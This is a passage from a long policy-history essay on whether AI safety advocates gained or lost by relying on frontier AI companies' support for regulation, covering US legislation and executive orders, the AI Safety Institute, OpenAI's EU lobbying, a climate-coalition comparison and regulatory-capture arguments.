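A more practical weakness of the premise is that the senators did not hear the warning the advocates cared about most. Near the end of the hearing, Hawley summed up the risks as lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He did not mention extinction. Four months later, when Blumenthal recalled his exchange with Altman, he still described his own nightmare as mass unemployment.

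### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

If the companies' warnings changed policy, the effect should be visible in what the federal government did over the rest of 2023. On 8 September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for enforceable protections.

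The framework was a short statement of principles, archived in full as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a licence, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. People harmed by AI systems could sue the companies, and Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. The senators also wanted export controls, a public database of models and incidents, and strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, to guard against capture.

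The licences, tests and audits resemble what Altman had proposed to Kennedy, and the best evidence that the companies had some influence comes from Blumenthal himself. He held a hearing on the framework the following week, with Microsoft's Brad Smith among the witnesses. In the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, he says he had been "enormously encouraged and emboldened" by the response so far and by his conversations with industry leaders like Smith. He had reason to flatter a witness whose support he wanted, but his statement is still direct testimony that the companies' support gave him confidence to press on. It does not show that they gave him the idea.

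Plenty of evidence points to other causes. Hawley said in May that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness." ChatGPT's popularity had changed that. The senators' regret over social media was another likely cause, and Blumenthal voiced it again in September. The week before Altman testified, Durbin's committee had unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children, so its members were already inclined to regulate technology companies.

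The idea of a new agency was also older than Altman's testimony. Welch told the hearing that he had introduced a House bill to create a digital commission the year before. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software. He did not speak for an AI company, but he testified after Altman, so his remarks do not show that the idea would have spread without Altman.

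The senators also went beyond what Altman had asked for. They named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, though Altman had wanted licences only for later models. Hawley, not Altman, proposed the right to sue. Blumenthal and Hawley probably wanted to regulate AI anyway, and the companies' approval made licensing look less radical.

Blumenthal hoped to present a bill by the end of 2023, but Congress never enacted the framework. In September 2025, the two senators proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, explains that developers would have to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment or face penalties. The tests would assess the risk that people could turn a system into a weapon or lose control of it. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced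 AI systems going to market* (2025), the results would help the energy secretary design a permanent evaluation system.

By then OpenAI had publicly opposed SB 1047, and the senators had carried on regardless. Their bill also addressed the advocates' main fears more directly than the 2023 framework, which mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. A defender of working with the companies can still say that they helped prompt the senators to pursue regulation, but the senators did not need the companies' continued goodwill to keep going.

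### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Unlike the July commitments, it created a legal duty for AI developers. Biden based that duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to (Federal Register, 2023).

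Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that theoretical speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

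A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. The reporting duty did not let officials stop a release, so it was closer to the registration Altman mentioned in his written testimony than to the licensing agency he described to Kennedy.

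The order had much in common with what the companies had said. It used a compute threshold, which Altman and Microsoft had suggested, and it covered self-replication and biological weapons, which the companies had promised in July to test for. But the frontier regulation paper had also called for registration and reporting. The overlap shows that officials, companies and outside researchers were drawing on the same ideas, but not who persuaded whom.

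The White House also did not need the companies' consent, since the Defense Production Act let it compel them. Defenders of cooperation could argue that the July promises made the October order easier to issue, because a company that had just promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with the government could hardly object to a duty to report them. This is plausible, but the order contains no evidence for it, and a president worried about weapons had enough reason to act without the promises.

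### Knowledge, access and the US AI Safety Institute

The premise about technical knowledge has better support. At the May hearing, Marcus complained that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." Blumenthal's warning that companies would outmaneuver a weak agency was partly about the scientists they employed. In 2023, officials who wanted to test an unreleased model could get access only from the company that had built it.

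The government got such access through the US AI Safety Institute. After the executive order, the Commerce Department set up the institute within NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the evaluations as building on both the order and the companies' voluntary commitments. Of the three possible gains, this one has the clearest link to the companies' cooperation, because the order required companies to report information about their models but not to hand the models over for testing.

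The fullest defence of the institute comes from a critic of other parts of the advocates' strategy. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that advocates had pushed for binding rules too early, before the risks were tangible, and had provoked an organised opposition. He thought the AI safety institutes in the United States and elsewhere were the main positive lesson of the period, because they had built expertise that many sides respected and founding them had met much less resistance than passing laws. He expected their recommendations to carry weight when the risks became more concrete.

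Critics can object that when access is voluntary, the companies set its terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. A legislature could require access, much as the Food and Drug Administration requires evidence from drug makers.

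Under the executive order, the government had legal power to demand test results, but there were no settled tests yet, so at first it had to ask for the results of whatever tests the companies had chosen to run. That is a good reason to learn from the companies for a year or two, but not to leave access voluntary once officials know what to ask for.

### What became of the order and the institute

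President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. This removed the basis for the reporting duty.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

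In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not require developers to get a license and would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

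The centre was losing independence. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration was planning that month to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

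Leicht had seen this danger a month after Trump's election, when he wrote that advocates had failed to protect the order, and with it the institute's power and reach, from becoming a partisan target. He suggested they might have done better to spend the period funding the institutes and writing them into law. His criticism leaves room for cooperation with the companies, but it counts against treating an executive order and voluntary agreements as a secure result. Officials kept some capacity to test models, which is worth having, but outsiders get much less from it if the centre no longer publishes its findings.

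### Allies with other motives

Anderljung had accepted weaker recommendations in the frontier regulation paper for the sake of a broad coalition, which is a common political compromise. AI safety advocates had few votes and little money to offer legislators, so they needed allies who wanted the same rules. A company that supports testing in the hope of reassuring its customers still adds to the support for it.

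An ally's motives matter, however, when they predict what the ally will do next. A company that wants rules mainly to calm the public may lose interest once the public is calm, or may turn against a bill once its lawyers have worked out the cost. An ally's reputation can also affect how others see the advocates. Leicht noted that when advocates asked for extensive safety evaluations that also suited the leading developers, opponents called the request regulatory capture, and much of civil society turned its criticism on the advocates.

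Defenders can fairly reply to the point about reputation that any ally with real influence has enemies, so advocates can only choose which enemies to take on. In Leicht's own examples, alliances also hurt advocates who worked without the companies. In Europe, they helped save the AI Act, the European Union's broad AI law, by joining a civil society coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier for opponents to portray the bill's supporters as people protecting their jobs from AI.

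The danger that an ally will leave is harder to answer. The usual advice is to treat the alliance as temporary, tie it to a particular rule, and have enough other supporters to continue without the companies. That advice is sound, but an advocate who follows it has less reason to weaken a proposal to keep the companies' support. "Frontier AI Regulation" made that concession, and no company committed to support a bill in return.

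### Promises as a standard

Advocates could use a company's public promise even if they did not trust the company. The Future of Life Institute had done much the same in its March 2023 letter, which used OpenAI's own words against it. Senator Scott Wiener later cited the companies' promises in support of his bill, SB 1047.

The July commitments gave legislators something similar to work with. A company that had promised to test for biological and cyber risks could not easily claim that such tests were impossible or unnecessary. It could still object to the penalties, the deadlines or the choice of regulator, but there would be fewer questions to argue about. This is a reconstruction of how a promise might help, and it assumes that legislators know about the promise and care whether a company is consistent.

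One objection is that breaking such a promise causes a company only some embarrassment. A company could also keep all its July promises and still fight every bill Congress proposed.

Defenders can answer that companies that sell themselves as responsible care about embarrassment, and that a little influence over a company is better than none. How much influence a public statement gives advocates depends on its wording. Altman's statement that regulation was "essential" committed OpenAI to almost nothing, since the company could say the same while opposing any particular bill. The July promise to publish a report on each significant new model was much more useful, because anyone could check whether the report had appeared.

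## The case that trusting the companies was a mistake

Some people in the safety movement share the advocates' fear of a catastrophe but doubt that embarrassment can make a company keep its promises when investors want something else. They argue that advocates expected the frontier AI companies to behave like research laboratories that happened to sell products, when the cost of building frontier models was turning them into ordinary businesses.

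### Why profit would win

The argument starts with the companies' dependence on investors. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and a few very rich investors can pay for it, and they expect a return. A company that might refuse to release a finished model for reasons of conscience is a worse investment than a rival that would release it. Investors can move their money and computers to the rival, and researchers tend to follow the computers. So even a company founded for other reasons must act as if it wanted the highest possible profit, or it will lose its place at the frontier to another company.

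Companies often have a commercial reason to make AI systems safe, because customers want systems that do what they are told. Profit and safety conflict when a company could gain a great deal by releasing a product first, and when an outsider would have the power to stop it. Critics therefore expect companies to resist outside constraints even if they endorse them in principle. Compliance costs money, executives tend to think they know best, and freedom of action is occasionally very profitable. If a company sees that a rule is coming anyway, it will try to shape the rule to suit its technical strengths or to burden its competitors.

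On this view, advocates focused on the wrong things. Many studied the companies' unusual legal structures, which investors and executives can get around. Many also put hope in responsible scaling policies, in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will require if it finds them. A company can rewrite such a policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. Advocates might ask a legislature to turn the policy into law, but someone outside the company would then have to judge compliance and enforce it, as with any other law, and the industry would have written the first draft.

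The critics also think the movement put its people in the wrong jobs. Many advocates saw a job on an AI company's policy team as a good career step, though in most industries a campaigner who joined a company's lobbying office would seem to have changed sides. Even if the staff of these teams are sincere, managers can veto proposals that would hurt the business, and employees learn not to write them. The critics make an exception for technical safety research, where the company and the public usually want the same result.

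By 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander had pointed out how oddly close AI safety advocates were to the AI companies. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he imagined a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one happy community whose members went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, with two of its biggest teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

The profit argument fits almost anything a company does, which weakens it. Someone who accepts it can read opposition to a rule as protecting profits and support for the same rule as an attempt to shape it. Profit pressure can also give a company an honest reason to want binding rules. A company that delays a release on its own loses customers to its rivals, but it loses much less if a law delays its rivals too. Executives who feel trapped in a race might sincerely ask a government to slow everyone down. The argument is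 therefore stronger against relying on voluntary promises than against seeking a law with the companies' help, though it gives advocates a reason to read the companies' drafts with suspicion.

### The experience of two OpenAI directors

Events at OpenAI were something like a test of the critics' view of company structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, but the non-profit's board kept control and had a duty to the organisation's mission. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

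In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about the company's structure. They had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They thought that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They asked governments to start building effective regulation at once. TIME (2024) quoted another claim from their Economist article, that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable" even when intentions are good.

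Toner and McCauley knew OpenAI from the inside, but they had also lost a fight there. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, of the new board, replied in The Economist that they did not accept the pair's claims about events at the company. A reader could also blame the old board's handling of the dismissal more than the profit motive. In either case, the directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive but could not make the removal last, which weakens the case for relying on that power.

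Their article does not count against advocates who, like Anderljung and colleagues, already wanted a regulator. It is a stronger argument against the early, voluntary stages of those researchers' plan.

### How little a general call for regulation proves

An advocate in 2023 needed to know whether a company that called for regulation would accept binding rules when a legislature proposed them. The call was weak evidence that it would, because a company that would reject the rules also had good reasons to make it. Calling for regulation makes a company look responsible and may get it invited to help with the drafting, and the company remains free to object to any particular bill.

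An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how weak. Suppose an advocate starts out thinking that 30 per cent of AI companies would accept binding rules. Of the companies that would accept them, 90 per cent publicly call for regulation. Of those that would not, 60 per cent make the same call. Among 100 such companies, the numbers come out like this:

| | Calls for regulation | Stays silent | Total |
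|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept binding rules | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Would not accept them | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Of the 69 companies that call for regulation, 27 would accept it, or about 39 per cent. Hearing a company call for regulation should therefore raise the advocate's estimate of the chance that it would accept regulation from 30 per cent to only 39. The advocate would learn more from a company's silence, because only 3 of the 31 silent companies, about 10 per cent, would accept regulation.

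The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, 90 to 60, which makes a willing company only one and a half times as likely as an unwilling one to make the call. If only 30 per cent of unwilling companies made it, the advocate's belief would rise to 56 per cent. A second call from the same company adds very little, because whatever led to the first probably led to the second.

An act that unwilling companies had more reason to avoid would be far more informative. Suppose that 60 per cent of willing companies, but only 10 per cent of unwilling ones, would publicly endorse a particular bill with penalties in it. Among 100 companies, 30 of them willing, 18 willing companies and 7 unwilling ones would then endorse it, so an endorsement would raise the advocate's belief that a company was willing from 30 per cent to 72 per cent.

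The licensing proposals that Altman and Microsoft made in May 2023 gave the advocates somewhat better evidence that the companies were willing to be regulated than a general call for regulation would have. An unwilling company would be less likely to propose a licensing agency than to say that AI needs regulation. But there was no bill to endorse, and the proposals were much weaker evidence than an endorsement would have been.

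### What advocates could have known in 2023

Advocates could also look at how the companies had behaved when a legislature was considering a binding law. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since before ChatGPT existed. On 20 June 2023, five weeks after Altman's testimony, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

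The drafts of the Act placed strict duties on "high risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and said they were worried that the law would count general-purpose systems as high risk. That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the predecessor to ChatGPT's model, though it acknowledged that people could use it in high-risk ways. The company described its precautions at length, called its approach "industry-leading," and seemed to suggest that these precautions should be enough to keep its products out of the high-risk category.

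The company also wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. It thought rules on labelling AI content would be enough. It asked for exemptions in education and employment, such as for a system that drafts job descriptions. It also asked to be allowed to make safety updates without a long official assessment first.

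OpenAI got much of this in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, which still had to go through final negotiations. The text no longer included the amendment OpenAI disliked or earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It instead set out a shorter list of duties for "foundation models," powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, and OpenAI told TIME that it supported this separate category. OpenAI may not have been solely responsible for the changes, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose AI.

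Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read the white paper for TIME and summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate." He found it confusing that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its precautions, but objected when anyone proposed making those precautions a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request, that the Act had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

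A defender of OpenAI could argue that its two positions are consistent. Altman told Hirono that licensing was not meant for current models, and GPT-3 was weaker than those. A company can want light rules for today's products and a strict regulator for much more dangerous ones later. The white paper also predates ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI may have changed its mind since.

Still, an advocate who read the article in June 2023 would have learned that OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation had not extended to the most comprehensive AI law then under discussion. In May, Altman had also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark. All of this was public before the White House commitments and before Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, whose lead authors included OpenAI staff.

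Advocates could not yet know how OpenAI would respond to the kind of law they mostly wanted, one that applied only to future models above a high threshold. In mid-2023 the reasonable conclusion was that OpenAI might stop supporting regulation when faced with a real bill, and that a plan should be able to work without its support. The evidence did not justify calling the company's testimony a lie.

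### The US Climate Action Partnership

American environmental groups had tried a much closer alliance with industry. In 2007 several of them joined large companies in launching the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which pressed Congress for a cap-and-trade law, under which the government would limit total carbon emissions and companies would buy and sell allowances to emit. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) recounts that members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to long negotiations over the details, which ended in a joint blueprint in January 2009.

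Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey used the alliance's blueprint as a foundation for their climate bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010), and the House passed the bill that June by 219 votes to 212. But the Senate never voted on a climate bill, and in July 2010 its Democratic leader gave up on passing one.

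Five months before that, BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar left. Roll Call's *Three Commercial Giants Depart U.S. Climate Action Partnership* (2010) reported that the partnership thanked them for their "invaluable assistance." ConocoPhillips (2010) said leaving would let it focus on fair treatment for the transportation sector and on opportunities for natural gas, which it produced.

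Skocpol mainly criticised the bargain itself, which she thought was lopsided from the start, rather than the departures. A company could negotiate the most favourable draft it could inside the partnership while belonging to business associations that lobbied against the result. The environmental groups needed a deal more than the companies did, and their leaders had to stand by every concession or the partnership would collapse. So they kept making concessions, for instance on free allowances for polluters, and could not campaign for a tougher bill at the same time.

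She contrasted the climate groups with the campaigners for health reform, who won in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had local members pressing Democrats in dozens of districts to pass the health bill. The climate groups had no comparable network when the companies' encouragement failed to move the Senate. They had spent heavily on advertising, but their vague advertisements told people little about what the climate bill would do for them.

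Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, which belonged to USCAP, disagreed that the partnership was to blame. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, he wrote that USCAP had broken corporate America's "de facto veto" over climate legislation and was the biggest reason the bill passed the House. He said the campaigners had always known they also needed public pressure and had tried to build it, but they had little time and the other alliances turned out weaker. He attributed the bill's failure to poor execution, the recession, President Barack Obama's decision to put health care first, and a well-funded opposition that the oil industry joined in earnest in the summer of 2009.

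Skocpol had already rejected two of these explanations. The recession had pushed health care down the public's list of priorities too, yet that bill passed. She also noted that blaming the recession implied the attempt was hopeless, while blaming Obama implied it had nearly worked. In a rejoinder, Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, she insisted that the partnership's plan was bad, not just its execution. Yet she and Pooley agreed that campaigners had failed to prepare for the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009. Another response, Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, traced the failure to the radicalisation of the conservative movement, which many people outside the green groups had also missed.

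Neither Skocpol nor Pooley blamed the bill's failure on the three companies that left the partnership. Inside Climate News suggested that their departure might make the partnership feel freer to take stronger positions. The comparison is therefore a poor example of sudden betrayal, but it better illustrates the risks of making concessions beforehand to keep allies and of having no other source of pressure when those allies prove too weak.

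The frontier regulation paper involved a milder version of that trade, since it came with no promise to defend the result against anyone who wanted more. The AI companies had also given much less than the climate companies had. USCAP's members signed a detailed blueprint and helped get a bill through one chamber of Congress, while in 2023 no frontier AI company had endorsed a bill.

### What advocates have written since

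Not everyone who looked back on this period blamed trust in the companies. Leicht, who defended the AI safety institutes as part of a wider criticism, thought the opening for AI policy after ChatGPT was too small for advocates' ambitions. He doubted that their work had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. He pointed out that rules against future dangers impose their costs at once, while few people can feel the benefits. He also thought advocates had hurt their credibility by relying on the threat of AI-designed pathogens, because some officials came away more alarmed than the later evidence justified.

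All of that could apply to an advocate who had never trusted a company. Leicht also acknowledged that his case for waiting for a better moment would be much harder to defend if AI might become dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters first to warn people.

In a later essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argued that the safety movement lacked political leverage. He accepted that this was partly due to outside causes, because the mood had turned against Democrats and technology regulation, and people associated AI safety with both. His diagnosis still suggests a risk in relying on companies. Advocates who depend on an industry's influence lose it when the industry changes its mind, and may find that they have built little of their own.

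*Have we already lost?*, a retrospective published in April 2026 by a co-author of the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, deals more directly with trust. The author recalls that in mid-2024 the leading approach to buying time was voluntary conditional commitments, in which companies promise to stop or add safeguards if their models become dangerous. This approach relied on the companies to keep their promises, which suggests that the movement depended on them more than its public documents from 2023 show. By 2026 the author thought such commitments were unlikely to hold. Most companies had written looser policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own.

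The author also worried that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and said that the AI safety community did not really exist independently of the company. Commenters called this an exaggeration. One thought it plausible for technical research but false for governance and policy. If that commenter is right, the people best placed to criticise the companies' lobbying still mostly work outside the companies.

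Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked on AI governance, gives the harshest account in *What just happened?* (2026), which goes back further than the calls for regulation. He recounts that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in exchange for a board seat. He estimates that this was more than a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received. He thinks OpenAI's standing as an authority on safety depended largely on the safety-minded people who chose to associate with it, and that without them the field could more easily have disowned OpenAI's approach.

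Ngo believes the field is repeating its past mistakes. His list of current ones, reproduced in a reply to him titled *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, includes trusting Anthropic too much, as the field once trusted OpenAI. The second instalment of *What just happened?* attributes the community's failure to establish openly who was deceiving themselves or others to an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people".

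Several of Ngo's readers were unconvinced. One argued that drawing attention to powerful AI was always going to make some people race to build it, so it was not clear that anyone had a better option. Another thought the world was better off with Anthropic because it had done more good safety research than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place, and because it would probably support efforts to pause. Ngo can show that safety funders helped OpenAI, but not what would have happened without that help. His history is mostly about money and reputation, and he says little about whether advocates should have quoted Altman's testimony.

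### What the critics would have done instead

Critics who start from the profit motive think advocates should have treated the companies' policy papers as lobbying from the beginning, though they could still have read them for technical facts. In their view, advocates should have drafted bills without starting from the companies' own safety policies, and encouraged talented people to work for governments and independent groups instead of company policy teams. Because a company risks little by calling for regulation in general terms, advocates could also have asked each company in 2023 to endorse specific legal text that included penalties, and publicised any refusal.

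The companies' technical knowledge was a better reason to consult them than to let them help write the recommendations. Outsiders still depended on that knowledge in 2023, so drafting regulation without the companies would have been hard, and a bill from outsiders might have required tests that nobody could run.

Skocpol advised environmentalists to build a broad movement across the country while compromising with willing businesses. An AI version would have needed local groups, unions, churches and professional bodies with their own reasons to care. Pooley's reply applies here too, because such networks take years to build and political openings close quickly. In 2023 PauseAI was only a few months old. Advocates could have started building a broader movement then without expecting it to produce a law that year.

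Leicht preferred to build institutions first and leave binding rules for later. Other advocates answer that any serious bill will draw opposition whenever it is introduced, so delay only postpones the fight. They add that a movement learns to win such fights by having them. If the danger is as close as many advocates believe, there is also too little time to wait.

Some of these proposals conflict. An advocate could not both hold back from binding rules, as Leicht advised, and press the companies to endorse one immediately. Most of the proposals would also have reduced the access and publicity that the movement gained from the companies' support. Demanding specific endorsements would have reduced them least, because an advocate could have done it politely while still working with the companies. The advocate could also have learned something from the answer.

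## The charge of regulatory capture, and whether advocates fed it

Another group of critics feared that the companies would get the regulation they had asked for. Some thought a licensing agency would shield OpenAI and a few other incumbents from competition. Others thought talk of regulating future models would distract legislators from products already on sale. Several added that AI safety advocates were helping the companies, knowingly or not.

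### Stigler's theory and Yandle's Baptists

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in 1971. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each consumer too little to fight over, but it can be worth so much to the few firms it protects that they have good reason to organise and lobby for it. Stigler therefore expected industries to seek regulation, especially rules that keep newcomers out.

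Bruce Yandle, another American economist, later explained how such rules win respectable support. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from the same laws because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for the ban, and the two groups never had to meet.

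The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some companies may share their fears. But under Yandle's theory, a costly rule burdens small firms most, whatever its supporters intend. To answer the charge, advocates therefore have to show what the proposed rule would do.

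Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more strictly, as policy that harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition nobody had captured AI regulation in 2023, since Congress had not created a regulator, and critics could only accuse the companies of trying. A rule that hurts start-ups but prevents a disaster would not count as capture either. Wei and colleagues also note that most people who write about AI use the term in Stigler's sense, for rules that are too strict on newcomers, while scholars now also apply it to rules that an industry has weakened.

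Both meanings came up at the Senate hearing in May 2023, according to the U.S. Senate record. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus said "the other obvious peril is regulatory capture." He described an agency that looks busy while "nothing really happens," and rules so heavy that only the big players can comply. Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the country's history for 100 years, so he preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal warned about rules that let "the big guys" get bigger.

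Booker asked Altman whether it was dangerous for so few companies to lead the field. Altman said there were both benefits and dangers, and the benefit he named was that a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. That is true, but an incumbent would also benefit if a regulator believed it.

### Licensing as a way to shut out rivals

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, used Yandle's terms in a June 2023 essay. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him calling the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators" who tend to get what they want, including a cartel. According to Fortune (2023), he thought AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they liked, as long as none could use the government to hold back the others.

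In October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to get laws that would hurt it, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). In the same interview, he called licensing AI a "colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, though he favoured "thoughtful regulation" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry."

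Two writers for the free-market website Econlib applied Stigler's reasoning to OpenAI in 2024. They argued that the company could protect its profits by constantly improving ChatGPT or, more cheaply, by getting the government to reduce the number of competitors. They thought training costs already made it hard to enter the market and that capture would make it "virtually impossible." R Street finds a motive in how competitive the market is. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. Firms under that much pressure have reason to want protection, but a motive is not evidence that they acted on it, and many industries face fierce competition without asking for a licensing agency.

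Some of these critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm owned stakes in companies that licensing might burden, and LeCun's employer published open-weight models. Wei and colleagues question whether corporate figures make such accusations sincerely, and cite both men as examples. But the critics' interests don't make their argument wrong, just as Altman's interests didn't make his proposal wrong.

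Ng's explanation of why people talked about extinction is the weakest part of the charge. If fear of extinction were useful to large technology companies, more of their leaders would encourage it. In late 2024, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, collected public statements about extinction from the heads of the most valuable technology companies. Elon Musk was the only current head he found who had explicitly said AI might wipe out humanity. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had all played the danger down. Geoffrey Hinton pointed out in reply to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

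This evidence counts against an industry-wide plot but does not clear OpenAI. One of Lovely's readers objected that Altman's record fits someone who used fear of AI to win funding and support, then dropped it once it threatened profits. Lovely granted this was possible but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015 about the danger of AI.

The industry also disagreed on licensing. Google and IBM had spoken against a new agency, and in June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners." In December, The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) described technology leaders who all lobbied for rules in their own favour but wanted different things. LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of attempting the same capture, but the accusation therefore fits Altman much better than the other two,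 at least on licensing.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a careful case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023. They first argued that a government could not enforce licensing, because criminals would train models without a licence. The government could make data centres report customers who used a lot of computing power, but the amount needed to reach any given capability keeps falling, so officials would have to watch more and more people.

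Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, had taken 384 specialised chips about two months to train, and they put the cost at under $1 million. The training used about 550,000 hours of chip time, which would have cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest rental price they found and $2.3 million at the highest. They concluded that a licensing rule limited to the most powerful models might be more practical, but would gain a few years at most.

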